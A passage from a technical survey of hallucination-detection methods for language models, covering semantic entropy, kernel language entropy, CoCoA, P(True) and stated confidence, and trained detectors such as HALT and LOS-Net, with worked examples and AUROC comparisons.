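The discrete version of semantic entropy counts the answers in each group, so it needs only text. The standard version weights each answer by its probability, so a group's share is the sum of its answers' probabilities divided by the sum for all the samples. It normally uses the average log-probability per token, because otherwise longer answers would count for much less. The probabilities seem to add little. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the two versions tracked each other closely.

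#### The 2024 study in *Nature*

The best-known test is by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They focused on what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that also change arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Their definition excludes errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

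The main experiment tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and arithmetic, with 400 test questions in each. The models answered in one sentence, without the source passages that some of the sets provide. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, and one at temperature 0.1 to mark as correct or incorrect. They used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment.

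Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording, so grouping answers by meaning added about 0.10. P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked about its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.698, and a classifier trained on the models' internal activations had 0.687. The labels covered all incorrect answers, including consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot catch, so 0.790 probably understates how well it detects confabulations.

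Two long passages can differ without disagreeing about facts. If a model writes a biography twice, for example, one version may cover family and the other career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model break GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and each claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. This score ranked false claims above true ones better than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

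#### Later results

Semantic entropy did not beat P(True) in every experiment. In Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), *Kernel Language Entropy*, P(True) did better on four of five question sets for Llama 2 70B Chat, which the *Nature* study also used. The two studies share two authors but used different entailment models and different judges of correctness. For Falcon 40B Instruct, semantic entropy was clearly better than P(True) on two sets, clearly worse on one and close to it on the others.

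Scores have been much lower on newer models and other tasks. In *BEACON*, semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595, and Pawar and colleagues found values between 0.481 and 0.624 for GPT-5.4 on seven tasks. One reason is that semantic entropy is zero when all the samples fall into one group, which happened often, even when the answer was wrong. But Pawar and colleagues also grouped answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of each answer) instead of by entailment, putting two answers together if the similarity passed a threshold. They were thus testing this grouping method as much as semantic entropy itself.

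### Graded similarity

Grouping is all or nothing. To semantic entropy, "apple" is as different from "granny smith" as from "house", an example that Nikitin and colleagues use to argue for degrees of similarity. Their measure, kernel language entropy, starts with a table of similarities between every pair of answers. They scale this table into a matrix whose diagonal entries sum to 1 and compute its Von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics:

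Von Neumann entropy = −Σ λ ln λ, summed over the eigenvalues λ of the matrix

The entropy is calculated from the eigenvalues in the same way that semantic entropy is calculated from the share of answers in each group. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 nats if the answers have nothing in common (s = 0), 0.33 if s = 0.8, and 0 if they are equivalent (s = 1).

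If similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between groups, the split of 6, 3 and 1 gives eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, plus zeros, and the entropy is again 0.90. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable matrix can reproduce semantic entropy for any grouping. Suppose the three answers say "31 March 1889" instead of 1887, and have a similarity of 0.8 to the six that say "1889". The eigenvalues become 0.82, 0.08 and 0.10, and the entropy falls to 0.59, while semantic entropy would stay at 0.90. Farquhar and colleagues report an error of this kind, in which their method treated the model as uncertain because some answers gave the full date of a television launch and others only the year.

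Nikitin and colleagues compute the similarities without token probabilities. They run an entailment model on each pair of answers in both directions and add the two scores, counting 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The sums become the weights of the links in a network of answers. A function called the heat kernel then spreads similarity along the links, so two answers also count as related when both resemble a third.

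The study tested 12 models on five question sets. The table gives AUROC for Llama 2 70B Chat, with margins of error of 0.02 to 0.04.

| Question set | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
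| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

For this model, kernel language entropy did much better than semantic entropy, but its lead over P(True) was within the margin of error on every dataset except TriviaQA. For Falcon 40B Instruct, it was slightly worse than semantic entropy on Natural Questions and almost the same on TriviaQA.

Pawar and colleagues computed a simpler Von Neumann entropy directly from the cosine similarities of the answers. When GPT-5.4 read amounts from images of handwritten cheques, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, the value when every score is tied. Von Neumann entropy had an AUROC of 0.774 from the same answers and similarities. The sampled answers therefore differed in a useful way, but applying the threshold removed this difference, probably because two amounts that differ in one digit have very similar embeddings. The advantage depends on the model, since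 Von Neumann entropy reached only 0.581 on the cheques with GPT-4.1-mini.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) applies related ideas to the candidate tokens within an answer. It accounts for how the candidates' meanings relate, which should distinguish uncertainty about a fact from a choice between synonyms.

### Meanings not yet sampled

Ten answers rarely contain every meaning a model might produce, and the missing ones make its uncertainty look smaller than it is. McCabe and colleagues correct for this with a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen only once. If f of n answers are the only ones with their meaning, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the share of the total probability that the observed meanings account for, is

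C = 1 − f/n

The split of 6, 3 and 1 has one such answer, so C = 0.9, and the estimated number of meanings is 3/0.9 = 3.3. An existing correction to the entropy, the Chao–Shen estimator, multiplies each group's share by C to get q, and then gives extra weight to groups that a sample of n answers could easily have missed:

corrected entropy = −Σ q ln q / [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

The values of q are 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, and the corrected entropy is 1.06 nats instead of 0.90. When all ten answers agree, C is 1 and the entropy stays at 0, so this correction cannot help with the hardest cases. It also fails when all ten differ, because C is 0. McCabe and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that makes a second estimate of the number of meanings from the entailment probabilities between answers and normally uses the larger estimate.

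The true entropy was unknown, so they used the semantic entropy of 100 samples as a stand-in. With ten samples, the hybrid estimate was closer to that 100-sample value than either the plain or the Chao–Shen estimate for all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B on BioASQ, the mean squared error fell from 1.68 to 0.80.

Estimating the entropy more accurately does not necessarily improve detection much. Across the same models and datasets, the estimated number of meanings detected incorrect answers better than any version of semantic entropy and roughly as well as kernel language entropy. Pawar and colleagues found almost no benefit from the corrections on GPT-5.4, where AUROC changed by at most 0.025 on any task.

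### CoCoA

CoCoA, short for Confidence–Consistency Aggregation, combines token probabilities with agreement between answers. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues introduced it in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025). It multiplies the uncertainty u of the answer under test by that answer's average dissimilarity to N samples:

CoCoA = u(answer) × (1/N) Σ [1 − similarity(answer, sample i)]

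The uncertainty can be the negative log-probability of the whole answer or its average per token. For "It opened in 1925", with the token probabilities used earlier, the total over the four tokens is 1.37 and the average is 0.34. If the samples have an average similarity of 0.6 to the answer, the dissimilarity is 0.4, and CoCoA is 0.55 with the total and 0.14 with the average. Like SelfCheckGPT, CoCoA scores a particular answer, not the question.

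Because the two measures are multiplied, the score is high only when confidence is low and the samples disagree with the answer. An answer that matches every sample scores 0 even if its wording is improbable, which removes many false alarms caused by unusual phrasing. But a confident error can also score near 0, even when the samples contradict it.

Vashurin and colleagues also tried adding the two terms. They measured how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as one rejects the most uncertain first (higher is better). For the base model Mistral 7B on French–English translation, multiplying did far better than adding when they used the whole answer's log-probability (0.712 against 0.239). When they used the average per token, multiplying and adding were almost equal (0.735 against 0.737). This is probably because the total grows with length and outweighs the dissimilarity in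 a sum, whereas in a product each factor scales the other.

The next table shows how these signals performed on GPT-5.4 in experiments by Pawar and colleagues. The last column gives their TopK score, which adds the average top-k entropy of the sampled answers to the variance of the answers' mean log-probabilities. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, so the entropy term was zero and the score measured only how much the model's confidence varied between samples.

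| Task | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | CoCoA (whole answer) | Variance of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.580 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.670 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.694 | 0.560 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.681 | 0.709 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.621 | 0.745 |
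| Long questions | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.812 |

CoCoA beats semantic entropy on all seven tasks. The variance of confidence, a very crude measure, had the highest AUROC of all 13 methods on three tasks. It requires log-probabilities but not grouping or alternative tokens, and its extreme outliers make a threshold hard to set. Small differences in the table mean little, because each task had between 30 and 200 labelled answers and the leading method's confidence interval overlapped at least one other method's on every task.

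### Rephrasing and reasoning

Repeated sampling changes only the random seed, so if the wording of a question prompts a wrong association, every sample may repeat the error. A detector can instead prompt the model with several wordings of the question, such as "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" and "In what year did the public first go up the Eiffel Tower?", then group the answers as before. If the model gives different years for different wordings, it is probably unreliable on this point, even if its answers to each wording are consistent. The wordings must all have the same meaning, because otherwise the correct answers may differ.

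Developers can also compare a model's direct answer with the one it gives after writing out its reasoning. For the fruit-counting question, a model might reply 11 at once but count to 9 when it lists the items. The mismatch shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which. Developers cannot make this comparison fully with GPT-6 Astra, which has no setting that turns its reasoning off.

There is little evidence on how much either technique adds. Farquhar and colleagues mention rephrasing only as a possible extension. *BEACON* includes features for stability under paraphrase and for consistency between chains of reasoning, and its best run had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. But that run combined 31 features in a trained detector, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from these two techniques.

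### Asking the model to rate its answer

A model can also assess its own answer, which usually takes one extra call. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) developed P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The model answers a question, then is prompted with the question and its answer to judge whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability of the token for "True". Larger models did better. Results also improved when the prompt included several other answers the model had sampled, which makes P(True) partly a consistency check.

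The same researchers trained models to predict P(IK), for "I know", the probability of answering a question correctly, before proposing any answer. Models trained on trivia partly predicted which mathematics and coding questions they would get right, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the questions to which it gives a probability of 80%.

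P(True) needs token probabilities. Where a provider doesn't return them, a detector can ask the model for a plain yes or no, but this loses information because all answers marked "yes" get the same score. Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, compared yes-or-no judgments with SelfCheckGPT. For one open model, the judgments had a lower macro-F1 than SelfCheckGPT on both TriviaQA (0.68 against 0.76) and Natural Questions (0.59 against 0.70). They point to models' preference for their own text as one cause, and note that the judgment is also generated text and can be false. Cherif found the reverse on small models, where self-evaluation had the highest AUROC of six methods, 0.688.

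A third form is stated confidence, where the model writes a number such as "90%". *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests this in 15 leading models with 200 questions, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a calibrated guesser despite reasonable accuracy. More reasoning effort and larger models generally helped, but newer models were not always better. Two models beat the human tester.

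Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful for detecting errors. A model that gives 99% for every correct answer and 95% for every wrong one is badly overconfident, yet its AUROC is 1, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. Recent evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence can be lower for wrong answers even on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its odds for each. They excluded 13 after an audit, and the model attempted the other 87. The odds had an AUROC of 0.714 for predicting success. Ranking was probably harder because all the odds were 50% or more. The test resembles P(IK) more than P(True), since the model gave its odds before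 attempting a proof.

### Cost and settings

Semantic entropy with ten samples requires ten extra answers plus entailment checks. If all ten agree, grouping them takes nine comparisons, or 18 checks counting both directions. If all differ, it takes 45 comparisons and up to 90 checks. A small entailment model can do these with little compute. SelfCheckGPT with prompting needs more compute for long text. A typical passage in the original experiment had eight sentences, so 20 samples meant 160 calls for checking on top of the 20 for sampling.

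Fewer samples are often enough. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation for SelfCheckGPT with prompting fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Pawar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 samples and found the highest average AUROC at 10, though the best number varied by task. In a University of Oxford statement, Yarin Gal, the senior author of the *Nature* study, calls semantic uncertainty "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025), CoCoA may require too much computation where a fast response is critical. Sending the requests in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total cost.

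Temperature affects the scores directly. Suppose a model gives the answer 1889 a probability of 70% and the answer 1925 a probability of 30% at temperature 1. At 0.5, these become 84% and 16%, and the expected entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.43 nats, although the model is the same. A threshold chosen at one temperature may therefore fail at another. No single temperature is best for all tasks. When Pawar and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2, the average AUROC of their trained combinations rose from 0.634 to 0.706 on multi-step questions but fell from 0.700 to 0.461 on ambiguous ones.

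The grouping rule also matters, and studies that report "semantic entropy" use different ones. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark, keeps two-way entailment but uses a different entailment model from some earlier work. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.75. Pawar and colleagues chose a threshold for each task, from 0.80 to 0.95. A strict rule raises the entropy of correct answers because it splits paraphrases into separate groups. Loose rules merge answers that state different facts, which lowers the entropy of wrong answers. A published AUROC for semantic entropy therefore applies to one grouping rule, one temperature and one number of samples.

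### Questions with several right answers

All these measures treat disagreement between answers as a sign of possible hallucination, but some questions have more than one right answer. Pawar and colleagues cite a question about the size of a criminal jury, for which 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all correct because the size varies between jurisdictions. A model could give all four answers in equal proportions, for a semantic entropy of 1.39 nats, without making an error. Requests for an example, such as the name of a river in France, can have even more right answers. McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 questions with many acceptable answers, up to 722 for a single question.

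Entailment cannot solve this, because "six" and "twelve" differ in meaning. Adding the jurisdiction to the question would remove the ambiguity, but a detector would first have to identify that something is missing. The signals still have some value when questions are ambiguous. On AmbigQA, the set that contains the jury question, CoCoA had the highest AUROC for all four models that Pawar and colleagues tested, with 0.670 on GPT-5.4.

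## Classifiers that combine the features

A developer who relies on a single score only has to choose a threshold. With several scores, such as an answer's lowest log-probability and its semantic entropy, the developer must also decide how much weight to give each one and what to do when they conflict. A classifier learns both from labelled answers.

### From a threshold to a classifier

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total z into a probability:

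P(hallucination) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z)]

Suppose training gives z = −2 − (minimum log-probability) + 1.5 × (semantic entropy). The answer "It opened in 1925" has a minimum log-probability of −1.20. If all the sampled answers agree, the semantic entropy is 0, z is −0.8, and the estimated chance of a hallucination is 31%. If the samples split by meaning into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the semantic entropy is 0.90, z rises to 0.55, and the estimated chance is 63%.

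With one feature, logistic regression only learns a threshold. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses this as a baseline. The resulting probabilities rank answers in the same order as the feature or in reverse, so AUROC improves only if the feature ranked them in the wrong direction. Any further gain requires features that carry different information. The weighted entropy score of Moslonka and colleagues is a logistic regression with 31 weights.

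Logistic regression adds up separate effects, so a low log-probability raises z by the same amount whether or not the samples agree. Decision trees can make one feature's effect depend on another. A tree might first split answers at a semantic entropy of 0.5, then split only the high-entropy group by minimum log-probability. Boosting trains many small trees in turn, each on the errors of the earlier ones. Trees use only the order of a feature's values, so a few extreme values do little harm. In *BEACON*, where one feature had values as high as 500 billion, boosted trees had an average AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.660 for a neural network on the same features.

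Both methods need the same number of features for every answer, so the developer has to reduce the token values to summaries such as an average or a maximum. A sequence model instead takes the token values in order and can learn patterns such as a sudden rise in entropy at the start of a name. It also has far more weights to learn, so it needs more labelled answers.

### HALT

HALT is a sequence model that Shapiro and colleagues trained on log-probabilities alone, without the text. At every token it receives 20 log-probabilities, one for the chosen token and 19 for the most likely alternatives. Five more features, all computed from those 20 values, bring the total to 25 numbers per token:

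- Average log-probability: the mean of the 20 values
- Rank: the chosen token's position among the candidates, which is 0 if it was the most likely
- Overall entropy: the entropy of the candidates after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1
- Alternatives entropy: the same calculation without the chosen token
- Change in decision entropy: the change since the previous token in −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the chosen token's rescaled probability

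The table applies four of these to the two versions of the Eiffel Tower answer described earlier. In both, the model gave the word "in" a probability of 0.99 and then picked 1925, which had a probability of 0.30.

| Feature | Five years, nearly tied | 1889 at 0.69, 1925 at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0 | 1 |
| Overall entropy | 1.51 | 0.66 |
| Alternatives entropy | 1.28 | 0.07 |
| Change in decision entropy | +0.55 | +0.55 |

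Alternatives entropy separates the two versions most clearly, because removing 1925 leaves four plausible years in the first version but in the second leaves one year that is much more likely than the rest.

The remaining feature, average log-probability, is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across the candidates. Twenty equally likely candidates have an average of −3.00. If one candidate has a probability of 0.99 and the other 19 share the rest equally, the average is −7.17. Shapiro and colleagues mistakenly describe a high average as a sign that the probability is concentrated, but this doesn't affect the network's accuracy because it learns the direction of the feature's effect from the labels.

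HALT passes the 25 numbers to a recurrent network, which processes the answer one token at a time and updates a list of numbers that carries information from each token to the next. The network uses gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which learned gates control how much of the old list each update keeps. It runs in both directions, so its output at each token also reflects later tokens. This helps when only the text after a name shows that the name was invented.

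The last step, pooling, turns the outputs for all the tokens into one score. HALT measures the overall size of the output at each position, averages the largest 15% of these values, and converts the average into a score. The reasoning is that hallucinations affect only a few places in an answer, which fits the finding that the signal is strongest at the first token of a false span. When Shapiro and colleagues averaged every position instead, macro-F1 on the validation data fell by 0.018. Shares from 5% to 50% gave results within 0.008 of the 15% setting.

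#### Sequences against summaries

The main test uses 8,114 labelled responses from ten kinds of task, with log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B. Shapiro and colleagues trained several classifiers on the same 60,008 responses and compared their macro-F1.

| Classifier | Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Summary statistics | 0.418 |
| Logistic regression | Summary statistics | 0.430 |
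| Random guessing in proportion to the classes | None | 0.507 |
| GRU, forwards only | Token sequence | 0.600 |
| Transformer | Token sequence | 0.618 |
| HALT (GRU in both directions) | Token sequence | 0.670 |

Shapiro and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.430 and 0.670 to the order of the values, which the summaries discard. The gap probably overstates the effect of discarding the order, because both summary classifiers did worse than random guessing. Macro-F1 depends on the threshold, and the study applied one threshold to all ten kinds of task. If typical log-probabilities differ between tasks, a single threshold can flag nearly everything in one task and nothing in another, even when the scores rank answers fairly well within each task.

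This effect can be large. On RAGTruth, the collection of responses with marked false spans, perplexity with a fixed threshold had a macro-F1 of 0.260, compared with 0.657 for HALT, but their AUROCs were much closer, at 0.630 and 0.707. HALT is therefore moderately better at ranking responses, but its larger practical advantage is that one threshold works across different tasks, which matters for a detector that has to check mixed requests. On the whole test set, HALT had an AUROC of 0.72, well above that of answer length alone.

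#### What each feature adds

Shapiro and colleagues also trained versions of HALT with different inputs, starting with the 20 log-probabilities and adding the other features one at a time.

| Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 20 log-probabilities | 0.616 |
| + average log-probability | 0.618 |
| + alternatives entropy | 0.647 |
| + rank | 0.657 |
| + overall entropy | 0.660 |
| + change in decision entropy (full HALT) | 0.670 |
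| The five features without the 20 log-probabilities | 0.638 |

Adding the five features raised macro-F1 by 0.054, even though a large enough network could compute them all from the log-probabilities. The features alone also did better than the 20 values they are computed from. They probably help because 60,000 responses are too few for the network to learn the formulas.

Alternatives entropy produced the largest gain, 0.029, but each gain depends on the order in which the features were added. Overall entropy added only 0.003, perhaps because the classifier already included alternatives entropy, which is closely related.

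HALT scored 0.658 with the log-probabilities of ten candidate tokens at each position, 0.635 with five, and 0.593 with only the chosen token's. This drop is fairly small, so a sequence model can still be useful when a provider returns only one log-probability per token.

#### Comparison with a text classifier

A detector could also learn to recognise hallucinations from a response's wording. To test this, Shapiro and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a language model for classifying text, on the same responses as HALT. The table also includes a second HALT detector, trained on log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B. The training data for all three detectors came from the first four tasks only.

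| Task | Text classifier | HALT (Llama) | HALT (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| Describing data | 0.601 | 0.729 | 0.730 |
| Question answering | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.688 |
| Summarisation | 0.596 | 0.669 | 0.708 |
| Algorithmic reasoning | 0.431 | 0.768 | 0.327 |
| Code | 0.462 | 0.477 | 0.397 |
| Common sense | 0.534 | 0.567 | 0.413 |
| Mathematics | 0.541 | 0.727 | 0.629 |
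| Symbolic reasoning | 0.586 | 0.654 | 0.498 |
| World knowledge | 0.528 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| All responses together | 0.619 | 0.670 | 0.627 |

With Llama's log-probabilities, HALT beat the text classifier on all ten tasks, and Shapiro and colleagues conclude that the log-probabilities contain information that the text does not. With Qwen's, HALT lost to the text classifier on six tasks and scored only slightly higher overall. They tuned HALT's settings mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, which may explain part of the difference. Detectors for eight models, ranging from 360 million to 70 billion parameters, had macro-F1 scores between 0.593 and 0.670, and the one for Llama 3.1 8B scored highest.

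Some of the gaps were also measured on few examples. The test set for world knowledge has 182 responses, of which only 36 are correct. On code, even the Llama version scored below random guessing, while a threshold on average alternatives entropy reached 0.667.

#### Teacher forcing and the model's own answers

All of these results use teacher forcing, so Llama or Qwen supplied only the probabilities for text by other writers. HALT thus learned to detect text that is unusual for the scoring model in ways associated with hallucination. If the false and correct answers in a dataset come from different writers, a detector can partly learn to tell the writers apart. Most of the responses were at least plausible under the scoring model, since only 2.07% of tokens fell outside its 19 most likely candidates.

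In practice, a detector usually has to check answers that the model itself wrote. Shapiro and colleagues tested HALT on answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for three datasets HALT had not trained on. They took the figures for the other methods from another paper.

| Method | CoQA (conversational questions) | SQuAD (questions on a passage) | XSum (news summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
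| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

HALT's AUROC was much higher than SelfCheckGPT's on SQuAD but much lower on CoQA. HALT needs no extra answers, while SelfCheckGPT used 20. These results suggest that HALT works on a model's own answers, but they don't show that it would still outperform simpler scores on them.

### LOS-Net

*Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) presents LOS-Net, a predecessor of HALT. LOS-Net also learns from the sequence of probability distributions, but it takes up to 1,000 candidates per token and uses a transformer instead of a recurrent network. A transformer's attention mechanism lets every position draw directly on every other. LOS-Net has about 1 million parameters.

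At each token, LOS-Net sorts the probabilities from high to low and keeps the top K. Sorting lets the same network take input from models with different vocabularies, but it removes the identity of the words, so the input doesn't show whether the second candidate is a different year or a synonym.

Sorting also hides which candidate the model chose, so LOS-Net adds the chosen token's probability and rank. Rank matters because a probability of 0.1 can mean different things. It may belong to the leading candidate among many weak ones, or to an unlikely token that sampling picked over a favourite at 0.9. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (2025), gives the formula:

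encoding = p × r × w₁ + p × w₂

Here p is the chosen token's probability, r is its rank scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and w₁ and w₂ are lists of learned weights.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove that a network of this form can approximate many existing scores, including the average, minimum and maximum token probability. Each of these scores is a sum of values over the tokens that meet some condition. For the minimum, only the least likely token meets it. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

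The experiments used three datasets, with 10,000 training answers for each. HotpotQA questions require several facts, and the models answered them without the supporting documents. For IMDB, the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and for Movies, they named the actor who played a role. The researchers labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. The table gives AUROC for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

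| Detector | HotpotQA (Mistral / Llama) | IMDB (Mistral / Llama) | Movies (Mistral / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best untrained probability score | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.57 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.72 |
| Transformer on chosen tokens only | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.76 |
| LOS-Net | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.77 |
| Classifier on internal activations | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.92 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.78 |

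LOS-Net beat every other output-based detector in all six cases and came close to the classifier on activations in most of them. Some of this performance came from using the alternative tokens. The detector in the third row, which had only the probability and rank of each chosen token, had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.06 lower than LOS-Net's.

The very large gain on IMDB came mostly from training on labels, since the detector without alternatives already reached 0.90 for Mistral. With only two possible answers and 10,000 examples, a classifier may learn patterns specific to that task, such as one answer being wrong more often than the other. On the more open questions in HotpotQA and Movies, LOS-Net beat the best untrained probability score by 0.02 to 0.10.

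LOS-Net can work well with far fewer than 1,000 candidate tokens. With ten, its AUROC for Mistral on HotpotQA fell only from 0.729 to 0.718. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that it checks an answer in about a hundred-thousandth of a second once the probabilities are available. On their hardware, Mistral took almost two seconds to generate one answer, and semantic entropy needs about ten.

The two sequence models, HALT and LOS-Net, each did better in their own authors' setting. Shapiro and colleagues rebuilt LOS-Net with 20 candidates and trained it on their mixed tasks, where it scored a macro-F1 of 0.613 against HALT's 0.670. They also report that HALT scored an AUROC of 0.65 on HotpotQA and 0.66 on Movies without training on either dataset, while LOS-Net, which had trained on them, scored 0.69 and 0.77. Training a detector on the kind of questions it will be tested on probably matters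 more than the choice of network.

### TopK, Gated and Stacked

HALT and LOS-Net examine a single answer, while Pawar and colleagues sample ten answers to each question. Two of their methods, Gated and Stacked, combine the answers' token probabilities with how much the answers differ in meaning, because token probabilities may still vary when all ten answers agree.

TopK, described earlier, uses only the token probabilities and needs no training.

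Gated uses one signal at a time. If the answers fall into two or more groups, the score is an entropy computed from their meanings. If they form one group, the score comes from a logistic regression on 14 token features. These include the average of each answer's highest token entropy and the smallest gap between the two leading candidate tokens.

This design has a weakness when a developer ranks all the questions together, because the two branches produce scores that aren't comparable. A question on which nine answers agree and one differs gets a semantic entropy of 0.33. A question on which all ten agree can get a probability of 0.60 from the logistic regression, and so rank as more suspicious.

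Stacked gives all the features to one classifier. It computes more than 30 token features for each answer, summarises them over the ten answers, and adds the number of groups and a measure of semantic disagreement. The three variants of Stacked differ only in how they measure this disagreement. Each task has at most 200 questions, so a classifier with this many features could overfit the training data. Stacked therefore uses principal component analysis to replace correlated features with at most 15 combinations of them. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights then produces the score.

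#### Results

The study covers four models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini) and seven datasets. Two of the 28 model-dataset pairs were unusable because Llama can't read images and gave no correct answers to the long questions. The table gives the AUROC of one variant of each method for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Task | TopK | CoCoA (whole answer) | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.747 | 0.687 | 0.619 | 0.763 |
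| Ambiguous questions | 0.637 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.532 |
| Financial summaries | 0.611 | 0.513 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.664 | 0.681 | 0.677 | 0.621 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.451 | 0.575 | 0.729 | 0.758 |
| Long questions | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.731 | 0.683 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.600 | 0.618 | 0.637 | 0.760 |

Stacked had the highest AUROC or tied for it in 11 of the 26 comparisons. CoCoA led or tied in seven, TopK led in five, Gated in three and the purely semantic scores in one. Stacked was also the most consistent, coming within 0.05 of the best method in 20 comparisons and within 0.02 in 16. These counts use the best of Stacked's three variants in each comparison, while TopK has only one version. The variants usually score about the same, so this probably helped Stacked only a little.

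Training on labels did not always help. On ambiguous questions, CoCoA, which is untrained, scored highest for every model, while Stacked was close to chance for GPT-4.1-mini. Stacked's performance also depends on its settings when labels are scarce. The long-question set has only 30 items, which leaves 24 for training in each round, and Stacked's average AUROC on it ranged from 0.485 to 0.624 across 15 combinations of settings.

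With so few questions, most of the differences between leading methods are uncertain. When Pawar and colleagues pooled the test predictions for the finance and law questions, Stacked had an AUROC of 0.746 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.82) and TopK had 0.735 (0.66 to 0.81).

Some differences are still clear. On reading comprehension, Stacked's interval (0.68 to 0.83) is well above TopK's (0.37 to 0.55) and overlaps only Gated's, which also trains on labels. Training on labels evidently helped on that task, although much of the signal came from answer length.

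#### When the provider returns one candidate

Because GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, the classifiers in Stacked and Gated could not use top-k entropy or the gap between the top two candidates. On GPT-5.4, methods trained without labels ranked first or tied for first on six of the seven tasks.

Pawar and colleagues recomputed the GPT-4.1-mini results with fewer candidates to measure how much the missing ones matter. On the finance and law questions, going from one candidate to three raised AUROC from 0.621 to 0.721 for TopK and from 0.634 to 0.741 for Stacked. Many errors on this task change only a date or an amount, and the alternatives at that token may reveal the model's uncertainty.

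The loss from having fewer candidates varies greatly between methods. Averaged over the seven tasks, Gated's AUROC was 0.51 with one candidate and 0.63 with two, while TopK's was 0.58 with one and 0.63 with five. Stacked averaged 0.65 with either one or five, because losses on other tasks offset its gain on the finance and law questions. The missing candidates therefore explain only part of the difference between GPT-5.4 and the other models.

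### Using a detector on another model

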